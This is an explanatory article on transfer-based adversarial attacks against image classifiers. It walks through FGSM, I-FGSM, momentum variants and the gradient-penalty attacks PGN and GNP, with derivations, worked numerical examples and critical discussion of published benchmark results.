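# Gradient penalties in transferable adversarial attacks

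## Attacking one model to fool another

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that the classifier picks a wrong label. A person usually notices nothing, or at most faint noise. An adversarial example made on one network often fails to transfer, meaning that it doesn't fool another network. Researchers add a gradient penalty to the attack to make such failures less common. The penalty steers the picture towards a flat maximum, a region where the classifier's error is high and stays high under small further changes.

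Somewhat surprisingly, adversarial examples transfer between models. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) noted that networks with different architectures, trained on different subsets of the data, often misclassify the same altered picture. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) gives the common explanation that different models learn similar decision boundaries around a given picture. A decision boundary is where a small change of pixels changes the predicted label.

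An attacker who has no access to the inside of a model can compute the altered picture on a different model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the original model, called the target. Some other attacks also do without the target's internals, but they send it many queries and learn from its scores or labels. A transfer attack needs no contact with the target while the attacker is making the picture. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, gives this as the main reason for the attention they receive.

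### The loss and the input gradient

The loss J(x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on a picture x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which for a single correct label is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

Training holds the pictures fixed, computes how the loss changes with each weight of the network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed and computes how the loss changes with each pixel value. The result is the input gradient, ∇ₓJ(x, y), which has one number for each colour channel of each pixel, or 268,203 numbers for a 299 × 299 picture with three colour channels. The attacker then uses this gradient to change the pixel values so that the loss rises.

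The pixels may not move far. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any one pixel value, and the usual setting is 16/255, or 16 steps on the 0–255 scale of ordinary digital images. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 or less because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if they perceive them at all. The whole attack is then a constrained maximisation: find the picture with the highest loss among all those within ε of the original at every pixel. (This is the untargeted version, where any wrong label will do. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label.)

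Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a one-step attack for the case where the loss is roughly linear in the pixels. The change in loss is then the sum of each pixel's gradient times its movement. Since the budget limits every pixel separately, the best move is to push each one by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, however small that gradient is. The loss then rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average absolute gradient. With n in the hundreds of thousands, many tiny pushes add up to a large increase in loss.

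### I-FGSM, step by step

The loss of a real network is not linear over the whole budget, so the gradient at the original picture becomes a poor guide as the picture moves away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient each time. The literature now calls their method I-FGSM, for iterative FGSM. With T steps in total, each step goes like this:

1. Run the current picture through the surrogate and compute the input gradient.
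2. Keep only the sign of each entry.
3. Move every pixel value by α = ε/T in the direction of its sign.
4. Project back into the budget: a value that lies more than ε from the original, or outside 0–255, returns to the nearest permitted value.

As a formula, with Π for the projection:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)) ], starting from x₀ = x.

When α = ε/T, the distance limit in the fourth step has no effect, because T moves of ε/T cannot add up to more than ε. Dong and colleagues treat the small step size and the clipping as alternatives for this reason. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds that clipping becomes necessary in PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM that starts from a random point near the picture and allows any step size.

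### Momentum

I-FGSM forgets everything at each step. Dong and colleagues gave it a memory, borrowed from the momentum method that speeds up ordinary optimisation, and called the result MI-FGSM. The attack keeps a running total g of past gradients and takes the signs of that total:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)‖₁, starting from g₀ = 0,

xₜ₊₁ = Π[ xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁) ].

The double bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute values of all entries. Raw gradients vary a good deal in size from one step to the next, so dividing each one by this sum puts them on the same scale before they are added to the total. The decay factor μ sets how much of the previous total carries over to the next step. Dong and colleagues tried values from 0 to 2 and found that success on other models peaked around μ = 1, where g is the sum of all the scaled gradients so far. At μ = 0 the method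 reduces to I-FGSM.

An example with three pixels and invented gradients shows the difference. It uses ε = 16 and T = 10, so α = 1.6.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 120 | 64 | 250 |
| Gradient at step 1 | 0.003 | −0.001 | 0.006 |
| Value after step 1 (both attacks) | 121.6 | 62.4 | 251.6 |
| Gradient at step 2 | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.03 |
| Value after step 2, I-FGSM | 120.0 | 60.8 | 253.2 |
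| Value after step 2, MI-FGSM | 123.2 | 60.8 | 253.2 |

In the first step the gradient's signs are plus, minus, plus, and all three pixels move by 1.6, although C's gradient is six times B's in magnitude. In the second step A's gradient is negative, so I-FGSM returns A to its starting value. MI-FGSM divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding them. The sums are 0.01 at step 1 and 0.1 at step 2, so the scaled gradients are (0.3, −0.1, 0.6) and (−0.2, −0.5, 0.3). They add up to (0.1, −0.6, 0.9), in which A's sign is still plus, so A moves up again to 123.2. Without the scaling, the larger second gradient would have outweighed the first, and A would have returned to its starting value here too. Two more upward steps would take C to 256.4, and the projection would return it to 255.

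### Success on the surrogate, failure elsewhere

Researchers score these attacks by attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that a given model misclassifies. The rate has been close to perfect on the surrogate for years, but it is much lower on targets. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced one of the two main gradient-penalty attacks, used MI-FGSM as a baseline, with Google's image network Inception-v3 as the surrogate. The MI-FGSM examples fooled Inception-v3 100% of the time and Inception-v4, the next model in the same family, 51% of the time.

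It would be natural to suppose that the attack is just not strong enough, and that pushing the surrogate's loss higher would close the gap. The earlier measurements by Dong and colleagues count against this. Their success rates, in per cent, for examples made on Inception-v3 were:

| Attack | Inception-v3 (surrogate) | Inception-v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
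| I-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 16.2 |
| MI-FGSM, ten steps | 100.0 | 48.8 | 35.6 |

Increasing the number of steps from one to ten makes the plain attack much better on the surrogate but worse on both targets. When Dong and colleagues varied the number of steps over the same range, I-FGSM's transfer declined gradually while MI-FGSM's held up. The pattern persists in current benchmarks. Wang and colleagues ran the same three attacks from ResNet-50 against twelve other models and defences, and their figures average 28.7% for FGSM, 21.7% for I-FGSM and 33.1% for MI-FGSM.

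The usual explanation for poor transfer is overfitting to the surrogate. Two networks may have similar but not identical decision boundaries near a picture, and each network has its own pockets where it is wrong. A greedy climb can end in one of these pockets, where the loss is high on the surrogate but unremarkable on other models. Momentum smooths the path and makes it easier to pass such pockets by, and Dong and colleagues measured steadier update directions with it. They also offered another explanation that is hard to dismiss. Steadier directions move more pixels further from their starting values, as with pixel A above, so a momentum attack makes a larger overall change within the same per-pixel limit, which may itself help on other models.

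*Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (Lin, Song and colleagues, 2019) sets out most fully the analogy that the word "overfitting" implies. Making an adversarial example is like training a network. The picture corresponds to the weights, since it is what gets adjusted, the surrogate to the training data, and the target models to the test data. Transferability corresponds to generalisation, the ability of a trained network to do well on data it was not trained on. If the analogy holds, whatever helps networks generalise is worth trying on attacks. Momentum fits this pattern, and so does the gradient penalty, which comes from work on flat minima in training.

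The analogy with generalisation is loose in at least one important way, because the standard theory assumes plenty of training data from the same source as the test data. Here the "training set" is often a single surrogate network, and the targets are not drawn at random from the population that produced it. The analogy is a good way to come up with attacks, but researchers still have to test whether any given idea carries over.

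Two other families of technique follow from the same analogy, and both are often combined with the gradient penalty or compared against it. Input transformations work like data augmentation, in that the attacker computes gradients on altered copies of the picture. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), for instance, uses random resizing and padding. Model ensembles work like a bigger training set, because the attacker uses several surrogates at once, typically by averaging their raw output scores. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate on a held-out Inception-v3 to 87.9%.

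### The usual test bed

Most papers on these attacks share a set-up, and Ge and colleagues' version is typical. They use 1,000 pictures of 299 × 299 pixels from the ImageNet-compatible dataset (ImageNet is the standard collection of labelled photographs for image classification), with a budget of ε = 16/255, ten steps, and μ = 1 for momentum. The normally trained models are Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2, ResNet-101 and ResNet-152. One is the surrogate and the others are targets.

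Three other targets are adversarially trained, meaning that their training data included adversarial examples with the correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried an early form of this on handwritten digits, where it cut a network's error rate on fast-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained only on examples made against themselves can stay vulnerable to examples from elsewhere, so these three models were trained with *ensemble* adversarial training, which adds examples made on other networks. They are much harder to fool, and the MI-FGSM examples that fooled Inception-v4 half the time succeeded against them 22.6%, 22.0% and 10.9% of the time.

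All of these networks are convolutional, a design that scans a picture with small local filters. Wang and colleagues add vision transformers, which divide the picture into patches and relate them to one another. The baseline attacks do far worse on these. MI-FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fool the convolutional VGG-16 57.9% of the time and the transformer ViT 14.5% of the time. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) assembled a larger set of 98 undefended and 92 defended models.

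Success rates can overstate an attack's effect because the standard formula counts every misclassified picture, including those the target would have got wrong without any attack. Dong and colleagues avoided this by choosing pictures that all their models classify correctly, but not every study does. In Wang and colleagues' results, one adversarially trained model has an error rate of 40.0% under FGSM, 39.7% under I-FGSM and 40.6% under MI-FGSM. Rates this similar across attacks probably consist largely of the model's ordinary mistakes.

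Success rates from different papers are also hard to compare. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, plain I-FGSM from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 succeeds 17.7% of the time at a budget of 16/255. *GNP Attack* (Wu, Luo and Wunsch, 2023), the other main gradient-penalty paper, reports 30.9% for the same attack, models and budget, but with 5,000 different images and a hundred steps instead of ten. If more steps simply meant more overfitting to the source model, the extra steps should have lowered the rate, so some other difference between the set-ups must matter at least as much. A ten-point gap between two attacks is therefore close to meaningless unless one team measured both under the same conditions.

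## Why a low gradient nearby should help on other models

A gradient-penalty attack gives up some loss on the surrogate to get smaller gradients around the altered picture. The usual argument for this trade starts from a guess about the two networks' loss surfaces, which show the loss as a height above every possible picture. The guess is that the target's surface has roughly the same hills as the surrogate's, in slightly different places. A picture at the top of a hill on the surrogate would then be a little way down the side of the same hill on the target, and its loss would drop less if that side were less steep.

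### The shifted surface

The argument has three steps:

1. Suppose that the target's loss at the adversarial example x equals the surrogate's loss at some nearby point, J(x + s). The shift s may differ from picture to picture. The attacker doesn't know it, but assumes that it is no longer than some radius ζ.
2. Walk in a straight line from x to x + s on the surrogate's surface. The total fall in loss is at most the length of the walk times the largest gradient along it.
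3. The walk is at most ζ long, but it could go in any direction. The attacker therefore has to allow for the largest gradient anywhere in the ball of radius ζ around x.

Together these give a lower limit on what survives the shift:

loss on the target ≥ J(x) − ζ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖, where x′ ranges over all points within ζ of x.

An attacker can raise the right-hand side by increasing the loss at x or by reducing the largest gradient nearby. I-FGSM and its momentum version aim only at the loss. The attack by Ge and colleagues, PGN (for Penalizing Gradient Norm), aims at both. Its starting point is the objective

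J(x) − λ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖,

which is the same expression with an adjustable weight λ in place of ζ.

### A sharp peak and a flat one

An example with invented numbers shows when a lower, flatter peak is better than a higher, sharper one. The loss has two peaks in one dimension, far enough apart to treat separately. The sharp peak has height 5 and curvature 100, and the flat one has height 4 and curvature 10, where curvature is the rate at which the gradient grows with distance from the top. At distance d from a peak of height h and curvature c, the loss is h − ½cd² and the gradient has size cd.

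| Shift between surrogate and target | Loss kept at the sharp peak | Loss kept at the flat peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 4.50 | 3.95 |
| 0.15 | 3.88 | 3.89 |
| 0.20 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 3.55 |

The attacker does better on the flat peak only when the shift between the surrogate and the target is above about 0.15. At smaller shifts the sharp peak is better, so the penalty weakens the attack.

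Suppose the attacker expects shifts of up to 0.2. The largest gradients within that distance are 100 × 0.2 = 20 at the sharp peak and 10 × 0.2 = 2 at the flat one. The penalised objective is 5 − 20λ for the sharp peak and 4 − 2λ for the flat one, so the flat peak scores higher when λ is above 1/18.

The inequality gives a loose lower bound here. With ζ = 0.2, it guarantees a loss of only 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 1.0 at the sharp peak, but the actual loss is 3.0 because the gradient averages 10 along the walk and reaches 20 only at the end. An attacker who sets λ equal to ζ to maximise the guaranteed loss would therefore switch to the flat peak too early, at an expected shift of about 0.105 instead of 0.15.

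The attacker cares about whether the target misclassifies the picture, which loss measures only indirectly. At a shift of 0.2, the target gives the correct label a probability of 5% at the sharp peak and 2% at the flat peak, so it would probably misclassify either picture. At 0.3 the probabilities are 61% and 3%, so the picture from the sharp peak certainly fails and the one from the flat peak probably still works. A flatter peak improves the success rate only where it keeps the loss from falling far enough to restore the correct label.

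### Flat minima in training

The idea comes from training, which minimises the loss over the network's weights, whereas an attack maximises it over the pixels. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described flat minima in 1997 as places where the loss changes slowly over a fairly large neighbourhood. One argument for flat minima is that they give the model a short description length. The weights need only a few digits each, because rounding them barely changes the loss, and models that take fewer bits to describe tend to generalise better.

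Much of the modern interest in sharpness goes back to *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016). They trained six networks with small batches of 256 examples and again with large batches containing a tenth of the training data. Accuracy on the training data was mostly similar, but accuracy on new data was 0.2 to 5.3 points lower with large batches. They then searched a tiny box around the final weights for the highest loss. The relative rise in loss was between about 9 and 220 times as large for the large-batch networks. Greater sharpness was thus correlated with lower accuracy on new data, although batch size may affect more than sharpness.

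The idea of a shifted surface applies naturally to training. The training loss is an average over a random sample of the data, while the loss that matters is the average over all the data the network might receive, so the two surfaces differ because of sampling error. *Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) explicitly assumes that, near a minimum, the two surfaces match after a random shift that is equally likely to be positive or negative in each dimension.

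Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, turned the idea into a widely used training method, SAM. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low training loss L(w). SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss, by minimising the worst case within a radius ρ:

minimise over w: max L(w + e), over all e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ.

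At each step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses it to update the original weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this reduced the error of one network from 2.2% to 1.6%. Foret and colleagues also proved that, with high probability and under some technical conditions, the loss on new data is at most the highest training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a term that depends on the size of the weights.

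SAM limits differences in loss, whereas a gradient penalty limits gradients. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) named both ideas in *Gradient Norm Aware Minimization Seeks First-Order Flatness and Improves Generalization*. Zeroth-order flatness is the largest rise in loss within ρ. First-order flatness is ρ times the largest gradient within ρ. Despite the names, smaller values mean a flatter place. They proved that the first-order value is never smaller than the zeroth-order value, which is the inequality above with weights in place of pixels and a minimum in place of a maximum.

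They prefer the first-order measure because a loss difference can miss how steep the surface is. A wide ball may contain one gentle valley or many narrow ones with the same maximum loss, and only the gradients differ. In a small ball, the loss may rise little even where the surface climbs steeply just outside it, and the gradient at the ball's edge gives some warning.

Flatness is a less secure principle to borrow from training than it was when SAM appeared in 2020. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that sharpness is not a good indicator of generalisation across modern networks of many kinds. The correlation holds in some restricted settings, such as one family of networks on CIFAR-10 with particular training choices, and is much weaker for vision transformers. The paper calls for a rethink of the intuition about shifted loss surfaces. SAM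 can still improve a given network even if sharpness is a poor way to rank different ones.

### From weights to pixels

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) applied this reasoning to adversarial examples. The paper includes a one-dimensional sketch of the surrogate's loss before and after a slight change to the surrogate's weights. After the change, an image at a sharp optimum stops working, while one at a flat optimum keeps most of its effect. The paper's attack, RAP, limits the difference in loss between the image and nearby points, so it is closer to SAM than to a gradient penalty.

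Wu and colleagues make a similar argument for their attack, GNP (Gradient Norm Penalty). They reason that if decision boundaries differ only slightly between networks, the difference hardly changes the loss in a flat region. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) gives much the same explanation of why examples in flat regions transfer better.

Ge and colleagues state the idea most precisely, as Assumption 1 of their paper. It compares two adversarial examples made from the same picture, using any small radius ζ. If the surrogate's largest gradient within ζ of the first example is smaller than its largest gradient within ζ of the second, then with high probability the first tends to be more transferable across models. The assumption does not specify how much more transferable the first example is, or which population of target models the probability refers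 to.

As evidence, Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, using a random nearby point instead of searching for the largest gradient. Average success on seven other models rose by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 points for MI-FGSM. They describe this as strong validation of Assumption 1, which seems too generous. The modified attacks transfer better, but comparing success rates can't show that a smaller maximum gradient was the cause. They acknowledge that the link still lacked a theoretical analysis.

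### The gradient at a point and the largest gradient in a ball

GNP, by Wu and colleagues, penalises the size of the gradient at the current picture, while the original objective of PGN, by Ge and colleagues, penalises the largest gradient in the ball around it.

The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak inside the budget. A penalty on the gradient at the point itself is therefore zero at the top of both peaks in the example, and the sharp peak still scores higher, 5 to 4, whatever the value of λ. A penalty can distinguish the two peaks only if it includes the gradients around them. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version for minima where the loss is quadratic. The largest gradient in the ball is then the largest curvature times the radius, so a penalty over the ball penalises curvature, while a penalty at the minimum alone is zero.

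A penalty on the gradient at the current point can still affect the path an attack takes. Low on the side of a narrow peak, the slope gets steeper on the way up, so the penalty grows with each step and pushes the image back down. Near the top the slope flattens, so the penalty pulls the image towards the summit, more strongly the sharper the peak. GNP's penalty may therefore steer an attack away from a narrow peak early on, but it does not push the attack off one once it is near the top.

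However, attacks confined to a budget often don't end at a peak of the loss. If the loss is still rising at the edge of the budget, the highest permitted point is on the boundary, where the gradient need not be zero. For the highest point to lie strictly inside the budget, the derivative for each of the 268,203 pixel values would have to reach zero before that value reached its limit.

I-FGSM also pushes pixels to the boundary by construction. A pixel whose gradient never changes sign reaches its limit at the last step, and the attack stops there whether or not the gradient is near zero. The size of the gradient at that point then shows how much a small shift could reduce the loss. If two images both have a loss of 4 and gradients of size 20 and 2, moving 0.1 straight downhill lowers the loss by about 2.0 and 0.2 respectively. This is probably the best argument for penalizing the gradient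 at the point itself.

Finding the largest gradient in a ball would take a search at every step, which Ge and colleagues call impractical, so they use random nearby points instead. The gradient at a random point can be much smaller than the largest one. Keskar and colleagues found that the loss around their sharp minima rose steeply along only a small share of directions, for example 5%, and was fairly flat along most others. If a peak in pixel space had equal curvature along 5% of directions and none along the rest, the gradient at a random point on the edge of the ball would typically be about √0.05, or 22%, of the largest one there.

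### Flatness without height is worthless

A clean picture that the surrogate classifies confidently also lies on a flat part of the surface. For cross-entropy loss the input gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label. At p = 0.999 this factor is 0.001, and at p = 0.01, as on a successful adversarial example, it is 0.99. The unaltered picture will therefore often have a much smaller gradient than any successful adversarial example, and an attack that minimised the gradient alone would have little reason to move. (Targeted attacks have a similar saturation at their goal, where the probability of the chosen wrong label approaches 1.)

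If the clean picture in the two-peak example has a loss of almost 0 and almost no gradient nearby, its penalised objective is about 0. The flat peak's objective, 4 − 2λ, falls below that once λ exceeds 2. The useful range of the weight λ is therefore between 1/18 and 2. Above 2, leaving the picture unchanged gives the highest objective.

Assumption 1 avoids the extreme case because it applies only to adversarial examples, but it doesn't require the two examples to have similar losses. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability Through Neighborhood Conditional Sampling*, Qiu, Duan and colleagues (2024) include both requirements in their objective, which rewards a high average loss in the neighbourhood and penalises the spread of losses there. They also compared nine attacks on 100 pictures, measuring how fast the surrogate's loss changed between each adversarial example and points sampled around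 it. Attacks with slower changes in loss generally transferred better, with rank correlations of −0.90 on ResNet-50 and −0.87 on Inception-v3.

All the examples in that comparison fooled the surrogate, so the correlation applies only to examples that already succeed there. Even among these, the method with flatter examples did not always transfer better. On ResNet-50, RAP's examples had a lower average slope than PGN's (0.065 versus 0.100) but succeeded on other models less often (79.6% versus 89.4%).

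*Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* measures flatness by the absolute variation in nearby loss, but notes that this variation is larger for attacks that reach higher losses. A strong attack can therefore look less flat than a weak one partly because it is stronger.

### Real targets are not shifted copies

The weakest part of the argument is its starting assumption that the target differs from the surrogate only by a shift. The target is better described by J(x + s) + r(x), where r stands for every difference between the networks that a shift can't reproduce. The guaranteed loss then changes by r(x), which may be large and negative, and whose size can't be determined from gradients on the surrogate. If the surrogate has a broad region of mistakes that no other network shares, a picture in the middle of that region satisfies every flatness criterion and still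 fails to transfer.

The assumption that one loss surface is a shifted version of the other is better justified for training than for transfer attacks. The training loss and the loss on new data are computed on the same network with the same weights, and they get closer as the training data grows. Two separately trained networks are related only through whatever similarity comes from learning the same task. Qin and colleagues' sketch covers only a slight change to the surrogate's own weights, a much smaller change than a different architecture. The much poorer transfer from convolutional networks to vision transformers also suggests that one small shift can hardly describe every target.

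Even a pure shift may do less harm than the inequality allows, because the inequality covers the worst case, in which the shift points in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For a 299 × 299 colour image, a shift of the same length in a random direction would typically change the loss by about 1/518 as much (518 is the square root of the number of pixel values), as long as the surface is roughly linear over that distance. It would also be as likely to raise the loss as to lower it. Large gradients are a danger to transfer only if the differences between networks tend to line up with them. That is plausible, since networks respond to some of the same features, but the shifted-surface argument gives no reason to expect it.

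Assumption 1 is also limited to small neighbourhoods, but Ge and colleagues found that transfer to normally trained models peaked when they sampled points up to ζ = 3ε away, or 48/255 per pixel value. The clean picture is never more than ε from the adversarial example, so a neighbourhood of that size always contains it. The inequality can guarantee at most the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, which at this radius is no higher than the clean picture's loss. It therefore can't fully explain PGN's gains at its best setting.

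## Computing the gradient penalty with two ordinary gradients

An attack follows the gradient of the objective it maximises. When that objective includes the size of the loss gradient, the attack needs second derivatives of the loss, which take far more computation than first derivatives. GNP and PGN avoid second derivatives by computing the ordinary gradient at two nearby images and using the difference to estimate how fast the gradient changes.

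### The gradient of the penalised objective

Let g(x) stand for the input gradient ∇J(x), and no longer for the running total in momentum. The objective that Wu and colleagues maximise in GNP is

L(x) = J(x) − λ‖g(x)‖,

where ‖g‖ is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Ge and colleagues arrive at the same expression for PGN, except that they evaluate it at random points near the picture.

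The gradient of the first term is g. For the second term, the chain rule gives the derivative of ‖g‖ with respect to pixel i: multiply each entry gⱼ by the rate at which gⱼ changes with pixel i, add up the products, and divide by ‖g‖. Those rates are the second derivatives of the loss, and the table that holds all of them is the Hessian matrix H. The result is

∇L(x) = g − λHĝ, where ĝ = g/‖g‖.

The vector ĝ is the gradient scaled to length 1, so it points in the direction of steepest increase. Hĝ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the image moves in that direction. The penalty therefore weakens the push on any pixel whose gradient grows along ĝ, and reverses it if λ times the rate of growth is larger than the gradient.

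H has one row and one column for every pixel value. For a 299 × 299 colour picture, that makes 268,203², or about 72 billion, entries. Storing them as 32-bit numbers would take 288 gigabytes, and the attack would need a new matrix at every step. But the formula uses only the product Hĝ, which is the same size as the gradient. Software can compute this Hessian-vector product without constructing H, either exactly by differentiating the gradient calculation once more or approximately from two gradients.

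### Uphill and downhill differences

The estimate comes from a Taylor expansion. After a short step of length r in a direction v of length 1, the gradient is

g(x + rv) = g(x) + rHv + an error that shrinks like r².

Subtracting g(x) and dividing by r gives Hv, with an error that shrinks like r. This is a finite difference.

Zhao, Zhang and Hu (2022), in *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning*, used the same estimate to penalise the gradient with respect to a network's weights during training. Training minimises the loss, so they add the penalty to it. They follow a weighted average of the gradient at the current weights and the gradient a distance r uphill, with weight λ/r on the uphill gradient. When λ = r, only the uphill gradient remains and the method is SAM, the training method of Foret and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues found that tuning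 λ and r separately works better. On CIFAR-10, one wide residual network had a test error of 3.53% with ordinary training, 2.78% with SAM and 2.52% with the separately tuned penalty.

GNP also takes its second gradient uphill, with v = ĝ. Substituting the finite difference into the formula for ∇L gives

∇L(x) ≈ (1 + β)·g(x) − β·g(x + rĝ), where β = λ/r.

PGN takes its second gradient downhill, with v = −ĝ, and calls the step length α:

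∇L(x) ≈ (1 − δ)·g(x) + δ·g(x − αĝ), where δ = λ/α.

PGN's formula and the one for training both take the second gradient at a point reached by stepping against the direction of optimisation, which means uphill when minimising a loss and downhill when maximising it. Both formulas add this gradient. GNP also maximises the loss but steps uphill, so it has to subtract the second gradient.

Both formulas estimate the same quantity, but noise affects them differently. Ge and colleagues use δ = 0.5, which makes PGN's update the plain average of two gradients. Wu and colleagues use β = 0.8, so GNP takes 1.8 times one gradient minus 0.8 times the other. If the two gradients had uncorrelated errors of equal variance, the combined error would have half that variance for PGN and 3.9 times that variance for GNP. PGN's update therefore smooths the gradient as well as penalising it, and we can't tell from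 a better success rate which of the two helped.

The main text of the PGN paper uses a finite difference to approximate H itself, but the formula divides by a vector, which is undefined. The proof in the appendix correctly approximates the product Hv instead, and the attack only needs this product.

### An example with two pixels

Suppose a two-pixel image is at the origin and the loss is J = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂², so the gradient there is (1, 1). The gradient along x₁ is always 1, but along x₂ it is 1 + 4x₂, which increases with x₂. With λ = 0.5 and a step of 0.1, β and δ both equal 5; they are this large only to make the effect visible. The uphill and downhill points are about (0.07, 0.07) and (−0.07, −0.07).

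The table also has a concave version, in which the last term is −2x₂² and the gradient along x₂ shrinks on the way up.

| | J = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₂² | J = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the origin | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Gradient at the uphill point | (1, 1.2828) | (1, 0.7172) |
| Gradient at the downhill point | (1, 0.7172) | (1, 1.2828) |
| GNP: 6 × origin − 5 × uphill | (1, −0.414) | (1, 2.414) |
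| PGN: −4 × origin + 5 × downhill | (1, −0.414) | (1, 2.414) |

In the first case the penalty reverses the move along x₂. A sign-based attack that moves each pixel by 0.1 would go to (0.1, −0.1) instead of (0.1, 0.1). The loss there is 0.02 instead of 0.22, and the gradient's length is 1.17 instead of 1.72. The penalised objective, which the attack maximises, is −0.56 at (0.1, −0.1) and −0.64 at (0.1, 0.1), so the smaller gradient outweighs the lower loss.

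In the concave case, the penalty strengthens the push along x₂ towards the top at x₂ = 0.25. It doesn't change the gradient's signs, so a single I-FGSM step stays the same. With momentum, it can still affect later steps, because it raises x₂'s share of the scaled gradient added to the running total from 50% to 71%.

GNP and PGN agree exactly here because the curvature is constant. Adding 10x₂³ to the first loss changes neither the gradient nor the Hessian at the origin, so the exact answer for x₂ is still −0.414. With this term, GNP gives −1.164 and PGN gives +0.336, so they would move x₂ in opposite directions. GNP's uphill difference overestimates the curvature, and PGN's downhill difference underestimates it. A shorter step would shrink both errors.

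However, Zhao and colleagues warn against making the step too short, because the two gradients then become almost identical and their difference loses precision. Wu and colleagues have another reason to prefer a longer step. They regard r as the radius of the region that should be flat, so with a very short step the attack would search for flatness only in a tiny neighbourhood.

### GNP's algorithm and results

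Combined with I-FGSM, each step of GNP goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient g₁ at the current picture.
2. Scale g₁ to length r and add it to the picture, which gives a point slightly uphill.
3. Compute the gradient g₂ at that point.
4. Combine the two as (1 + β)g₁ − βg₂.
5. Return to the current picture and move every pixel value by ε/T in the direction of the combination's sign.

Any attack that uses gradients can substitute this combination for the ordinary gradient. In MI-FGSM, for example, it goes into the running total.

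Wu and colleagues scale pixel values to between 0 and 1 and set r = 0.01 and β = 0.8, so λ is 0.008. With these values, the penalty reverses a pixel only if its gradient is more than 2.25 times as large at the uphill point. That is a large increase for such a short step, and it is most likely for pixels whose gradient starts close to zero. These pixels still matter because a sign-based attack moves them as far as all the others.

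The test used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and ten other convolutional networks as targets. All eleven classify the 5,000 original pictures correctly. The average success rates on the ten targets, in per cent, were:

| Budget | I-FGSM | I-FGSM with GNP | MI-FGSM | MI-FGSM with GNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 11.7 | 22.4 | 16.9 | 30.0 |
| 8/255 | 27.5 | 54.0 | 38.5 | 52.2 |
| 16/255 | 48.4 | 65.1 | 62.8 | 79.0 |

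(The paper gives 67.1 instead of 65.1 for I-FGSM with GNP at the largest budget, but the ten rates behind it average 65.1.)

GNP's main result, a rise in success rate from 27.5% to 54.0% at a budget of 8/255, is the largest gain in the table and also the least typical. Momentum raises the success rate by 5 to 14 points everywhere else, but at 8/255 GNP does slightly better without it. The gains over MI-FGSM are steadier, at 13 to 16 points across the three budgets, and are probably a better guide to what GNP adds in this set-up.

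The penalty also helped attacks that were already stronger. At a budget of 8/255, it raised the average success of the random resizing and padding attack from 61% to 72%. It raised that of TIM, which smooths the gradient so that it depends less on an object's exact position, from 42% to 58%. Wu and colleagues then combined both techniques against six defended models at a budget of 16/255, and GNP added 11 to 14 points.

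### Exact and approximate penalties compared

Ge and colleagues checked how much the approximation costs in transfer. They attacked 1,000 pictures with I-FGSM on Inception-v3, first without a penalty, then with the second derivatives computed directly, and then with the finite difference. All three versions fooled the surrogate every time. Success rates on the targets are in per cent:

| | No penalty | Exact | Finite difference |
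|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 27.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 19.1 | 30.2 | 28.6 |
| ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 47.0 | 45.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 35.2 | 45.5 | 44.6 |
| Running time (seconds) | 52 | 470 | 96 |
| Memory (MiB) | 1,631 | 7,887 | 1,631 |

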